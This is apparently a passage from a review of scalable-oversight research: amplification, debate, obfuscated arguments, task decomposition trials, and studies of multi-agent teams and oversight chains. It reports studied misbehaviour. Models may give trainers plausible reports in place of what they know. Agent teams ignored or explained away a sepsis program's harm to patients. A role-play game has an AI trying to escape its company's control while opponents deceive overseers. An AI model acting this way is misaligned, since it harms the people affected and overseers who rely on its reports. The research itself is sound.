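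Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would fool a judge for long, because judges could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more about the physics examples, because they could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track, and these looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and fail if a single step is wrong. After solving many similar problems, an expert may sense that an approach is suspicious but be unable to justify this to a judge.

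Nobody in amplification is trying to deceive, but Barnes and Christiano believed that the problem might still be an "important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate". When a reader asked why, one of them replied that H may split a question into subquestions that the model does not know how to answer. Suppose H tests whether RSA-2048 is prime by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors. For each of the million smallest ranges, X's best guess is that there is no factor, which is right in all but one or two cases. H combines these answers and concludes that the number is prime. X then trains on that conclusion, even if it could have answered the original question correctly. Anyone who checked a sample of the subanswers would find them correct, and would have to check the whole tree of subquestions to tell it from a sound one.

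Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### A partial answer from debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question a person can judge. The prover earns a reward for being right about the direction of the estimator's errors.

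Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which is enough to reject the conclusion. The prover cannot gain by challenging any of these 90% estimates, because it has no better information.

The result is that an honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every subquestion it raises. In addition, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's reward low, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated, using an amount of computation that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as comparable to the prover's.

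Stability measures how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, ρ is 100, because each step could be 99% likely to be right while the proof was certain to contain an error. If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the protocol somewhat less useful but safer.

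The guarantee also weakens with depth. With d layers of splitting, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while a prover that is right only a fraction p of the time can expect at most p/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. For the drug example with five layers, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/4,096, so η has to be smaller than that to distinguish the two provers. But the bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², which is nearly 17 million when η is 1/4,096. It also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, and for ten subclaims this is about a billion. These are upper limits, and a trained estimator might need far less, but "comparable" computation can still be a lot. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem, an error that three of the authors later found and corrected.

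This is real progress on debate, because it shows that an honest participant can sometimes defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. The theorem does not cover iterated amplification, where nobody is assigned to challenge how H splits a question, and it does not show that ordinary training will find the strategies it proves exist. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively.

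### Knowledge that splitting cannot reach

Both debate and amplification depend on a chain of steps, however long, that a person could follow. In 2020 Christiano worried that a model may know things for which no such chain exists. For example, a model may predict what Alice will say next by keeping track of what she is thinking. Its trainers can check the prediction against what she says, but not a report of her thoughts. Christiano called knowledge inaccessible if people cannot check it and a model does not learn to report it as a by-product of training on things they can check.

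If trainers rewarded the model for plausible and consistent reports about Alice's thoughts, a model that predicted what they wanted to hear would score at least as well as one that reported the information it had.

For amplification, this means some knowledge never gets into the training answers. A model may have learned from millions of examples to recognize software that will be hard to maintain, as an experienced programmer might sense without being able to say why. If H splits the question into steps that a person can follow, the combined answer may leave this knowledge out, and the next X will not learn to use it. Christiano feared that systems trained this way would lose out to less safe ones that used everything they knew. He compared the safer systems to a company that made every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities, and so used up whatever it did not measure,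 such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

Christiano, the paper's first author, concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own as AI grew more capable. He no longer hoped that amplification would scale indefinitely without other ideas, but he still hoped it would be useful well before it needed them. He considered it by far the best concrete strategy available at the time and knew of no other approach that made progress on inaccessible knowledge.

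## Tests of task decomposition with people and language models

### Early trials with film reviews and novels

The 2018 experiments used a program as the overseer, so they could not show whether people can divide up real work. Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied this with human participants. In its relay programming trials, each programmer worked briefly on a problem before passing it to someone new. A later trial, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. The researchers included Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, who had analysed the distillation step a year earlier. Evans, posting as Owain_Evans, explained that the trials involved no machine learning and aimed to find out whether amplification, debate and related methods are viable.

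An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, while a second expert chose quotations that counted against them. A judge saw either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step of the argument was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

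Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have given 51%. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the judgments, and two other settings it tried gave 59% and 55%. Accuracy was 65% with shorter arguments, in which quotations supported the main claim directly. This is too close to 69% to show that the extra layer in the full arguments helped.

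One mistake involved a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists kids and brats, and only the rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults. The second expert could find no short quotation that showed this. Some true claims failed for a similar reason: a paragraph could make a film sound good even though no single sentence revealed much about its quality. Wentworth had this kind of loss in mind when he argued that some problems cannot be split without missing something crucial. The trial was also a generous test, because the expert who split each argument had read the whole review, so it tested whether people can check and combine small steps but not whether they can split up a task that is too big for them.

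At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels, as described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Christiano was one of the project's two managers. A fixed program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised the passages, then summarised the summaries until one covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two attempts, and the researchers trained the model with a reward function learned from those choices. The 2018 experiments had not included this reward-based training. People could judge a summary of summaries without reading the book. Reading it would have made each piece of data more than 50 times as expensive.

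For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote summaries, and rated the model's summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5, as some human summaries did. But on average its summaries scored far below the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any individual step, because errors from every level accumulated in them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Raters at higher levels compared a summary only with the summaries below it, so they could not notice a mistake or omission from further down.

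Training at the higher levels helped little. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on all levels, and the last large model trained on all levels was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues did not attempt distillation. A single model that turned a book into a summary would have had to read far more text at once, and would have saved little computation, since most of it went into the individual passages.

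### Language models that divide their own work

In both projects, a person or a fixed program split the tasks. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model do it. They stored a long input outside the model, in a programming environment, and at first told the model little more than the input's length and how it began. The model then wrote code to search the text, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces. In the 2018 paper, H similarly looked up single facts in a context it never saw whole.

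Two of their tests used long lists of questions. In one, the model had to sort the entries into categories and combine the results. In the other, it had to find pairs of entries that met a condition, which takes far more comparisons. The scores, out of 100, depended on how many layers of helpers the model could call:

| | Model alone | Code, no helpers | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
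| GPT-5, entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, entries | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 gained from every extra layer, especially on pairs, even though its helpers were a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did worse with two layers than with one. It often wrote faulty code, and helpers that could also write code made the same mistakes. Deeper splitting therefore helps only if the helpers are reliable enough, as the toy experiments had suggested. The tests used only 50 questions about entries and 20 about pairs.

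Zhang and colleagues also measured how much advice on splitting problems helps. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could call helpers, and 65.6% when it also had hints on how to split the problems. In mathematics, helpers without hints cut the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while helpers with hints raised it to 32.0%. This is good evidence that an overseer who knows how to divide a problem can help even a strong model a lot. But the problems were built from linked subproblems, so a good way to split them was sure to exist.

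### Learning to answer without the subquestions

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab ran Qwen3-Coder 2,250 times with helpers, dropped the runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on most of the rest. Its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28%. However, the small model learned to write the code and call the helpers, which was the job of H′ in the 2018 experiments. It still makes those calls whenever it answers a question, whereas X learned to answer without them. The models in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also make calls when they answer, opening a separate context for each subproblem and passing back only the answer.

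Distillation can work well without splitting tasks. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), language models learned to imitate a Bayesian procedure that keeps explicit probabilities and uses them to choose its next question. On a puzzle about decoding circuits, the models' success rate rose from 0 to 93%, compared with 100% for the procedure. In a word-guessing game, their average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the procedure. This was easier than iterated amplification because the procedure they imitated was good from the start.

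*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two steps. One model learns to break a problem into subquestions, and a second uses them as hints. When the second model cannot solve a problem unaided, it trains on solutions it wrote with the hints, but sees only the original question during this training, so that it can later solve problems without hints. This is close to one round of the 2018 loop, except that both models learn from problems with known answers, which guide the training.

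Shin and colleagues' experiments with grids and addition remain closer to the full method because they repeated the cycle for many rounds, but they used only small networks and artificial tasks.

### Whether copies avoid the troubles of organisations

Christiano and colleagues expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than staff, partly because copies have no office politics or conflicting preferences. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of nine agents that all ran on the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals. In each team, a manager split a programming job into eight parts and gave one to each of the eight coders. The researchers compared the teams with a single agent that did the whole job.

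One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second job, a news recommender had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Since safety and cost conflicted, the teams were making a different tradeoff rather than simply doing worse work.

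Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they saw that it missed patients, they more often ignored this, explained it away or left it to another agent. In the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage, averaged across all the models, was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The link was much weaker for the recommender. The labels may also be biased, because the Claude model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support its labels with quotations.

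Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not close it either. A group chat helped somewhat in the sepsis task with the two strongest models. Putting one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable remedy was to do this and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. Even then, teams of Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind the single agent on the recommender.

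Removing office politics was therefore not enough. The coders resembled the decent people in Yudkowsky's imagined bureaucracy, who do their own part and do not stop harm outside it. Iterated amplification has some protection against this, because H combines the answers and can ask a copy of X whether the resulting plan would hurt anyone. The safety lead's success suggests that this subquestion would be valuable, but H has to think of asking it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

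### Repeating the step with stronger models

The method also has to keep working as X improves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a related chain, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger model. They had language models play four games in which an opponent tries to get past an overseer: the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape its company's control.

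They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer has rating E_G and the opponent has rating E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Adding steps to a chain makes the ability gap at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the strongest opponent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each of those points is worth one point in the game. If players of equal ability are evenly matched, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead gives overseers a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two 58% and a chain of four 52%. More steps can therefore help when the game favours the overseer, but adding too many lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

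For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for flawed code and 9.4% for the escape game, using the best number of steps for each. The debate result is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates were lower for stronger opponents.

These numbers weigh against the view that a chain of small steps is safe simply because the steps are small, but they are not direct estimates for iterated amplification. The models played only single steps, and the researchers calculated the results for longer chains by assuming that the steps were independent. The opponents also had instructions to deceive, whereas Christiano hoped to build up from weak models with no harmful aims, so the estimates apply more closely to a chain in which that hope has already failed.

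### Training on checkable answers

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI alignment, had the impression that language models reason too poorly for iterated amplification to raise their abilities without limit, and that AI companies therefore improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Dai asked whether the weakness lay in today's models, in human reasoning, or in the idea that any reasoner can improve indefinitely just by repeating amplification.

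One person replied that the two approaches overlap, because much of the gain from checkable answers comes from letting a model work out an answer slowly and then training it to reach that answer faster, as distillation does. They also thought that reasoning cannot make up for missing evidence, and that gathering evidence often takes much less effort than reasoning. A large team of copies of X could study a transit plan for years without learning how many people would ride a new line, if nobody had collected the data to predict it.

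Iterated amplification was meant to work without an outside check, but the companies' training needs one to identify which of the slow attempts are worth learning from. The companies' choice is therefore weak evidence about the tasks iterated amplification was designed for, which have no known answers.

Where nobody can write such a check, people may still be able to supply part of one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider multiple-choice questions that are too broad for any single expert. A heart specialist who cannot identify a disease may still be sure that it is not a heart disease. Suppose each question has K options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, chosen at random. If a model avoids the ruled-out option in a fraction q of its answers, an unbiased estimate of its accuracy is

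(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 90%, the estimate is 70%. Yin and colleagues used these estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, and the agents' performance improved. Such estimates provide an outside score even when no expert knows the answer, but somebody has to list the options in advance and find an expert on each. Such a list is seldom available for questions about how to design a transit system.
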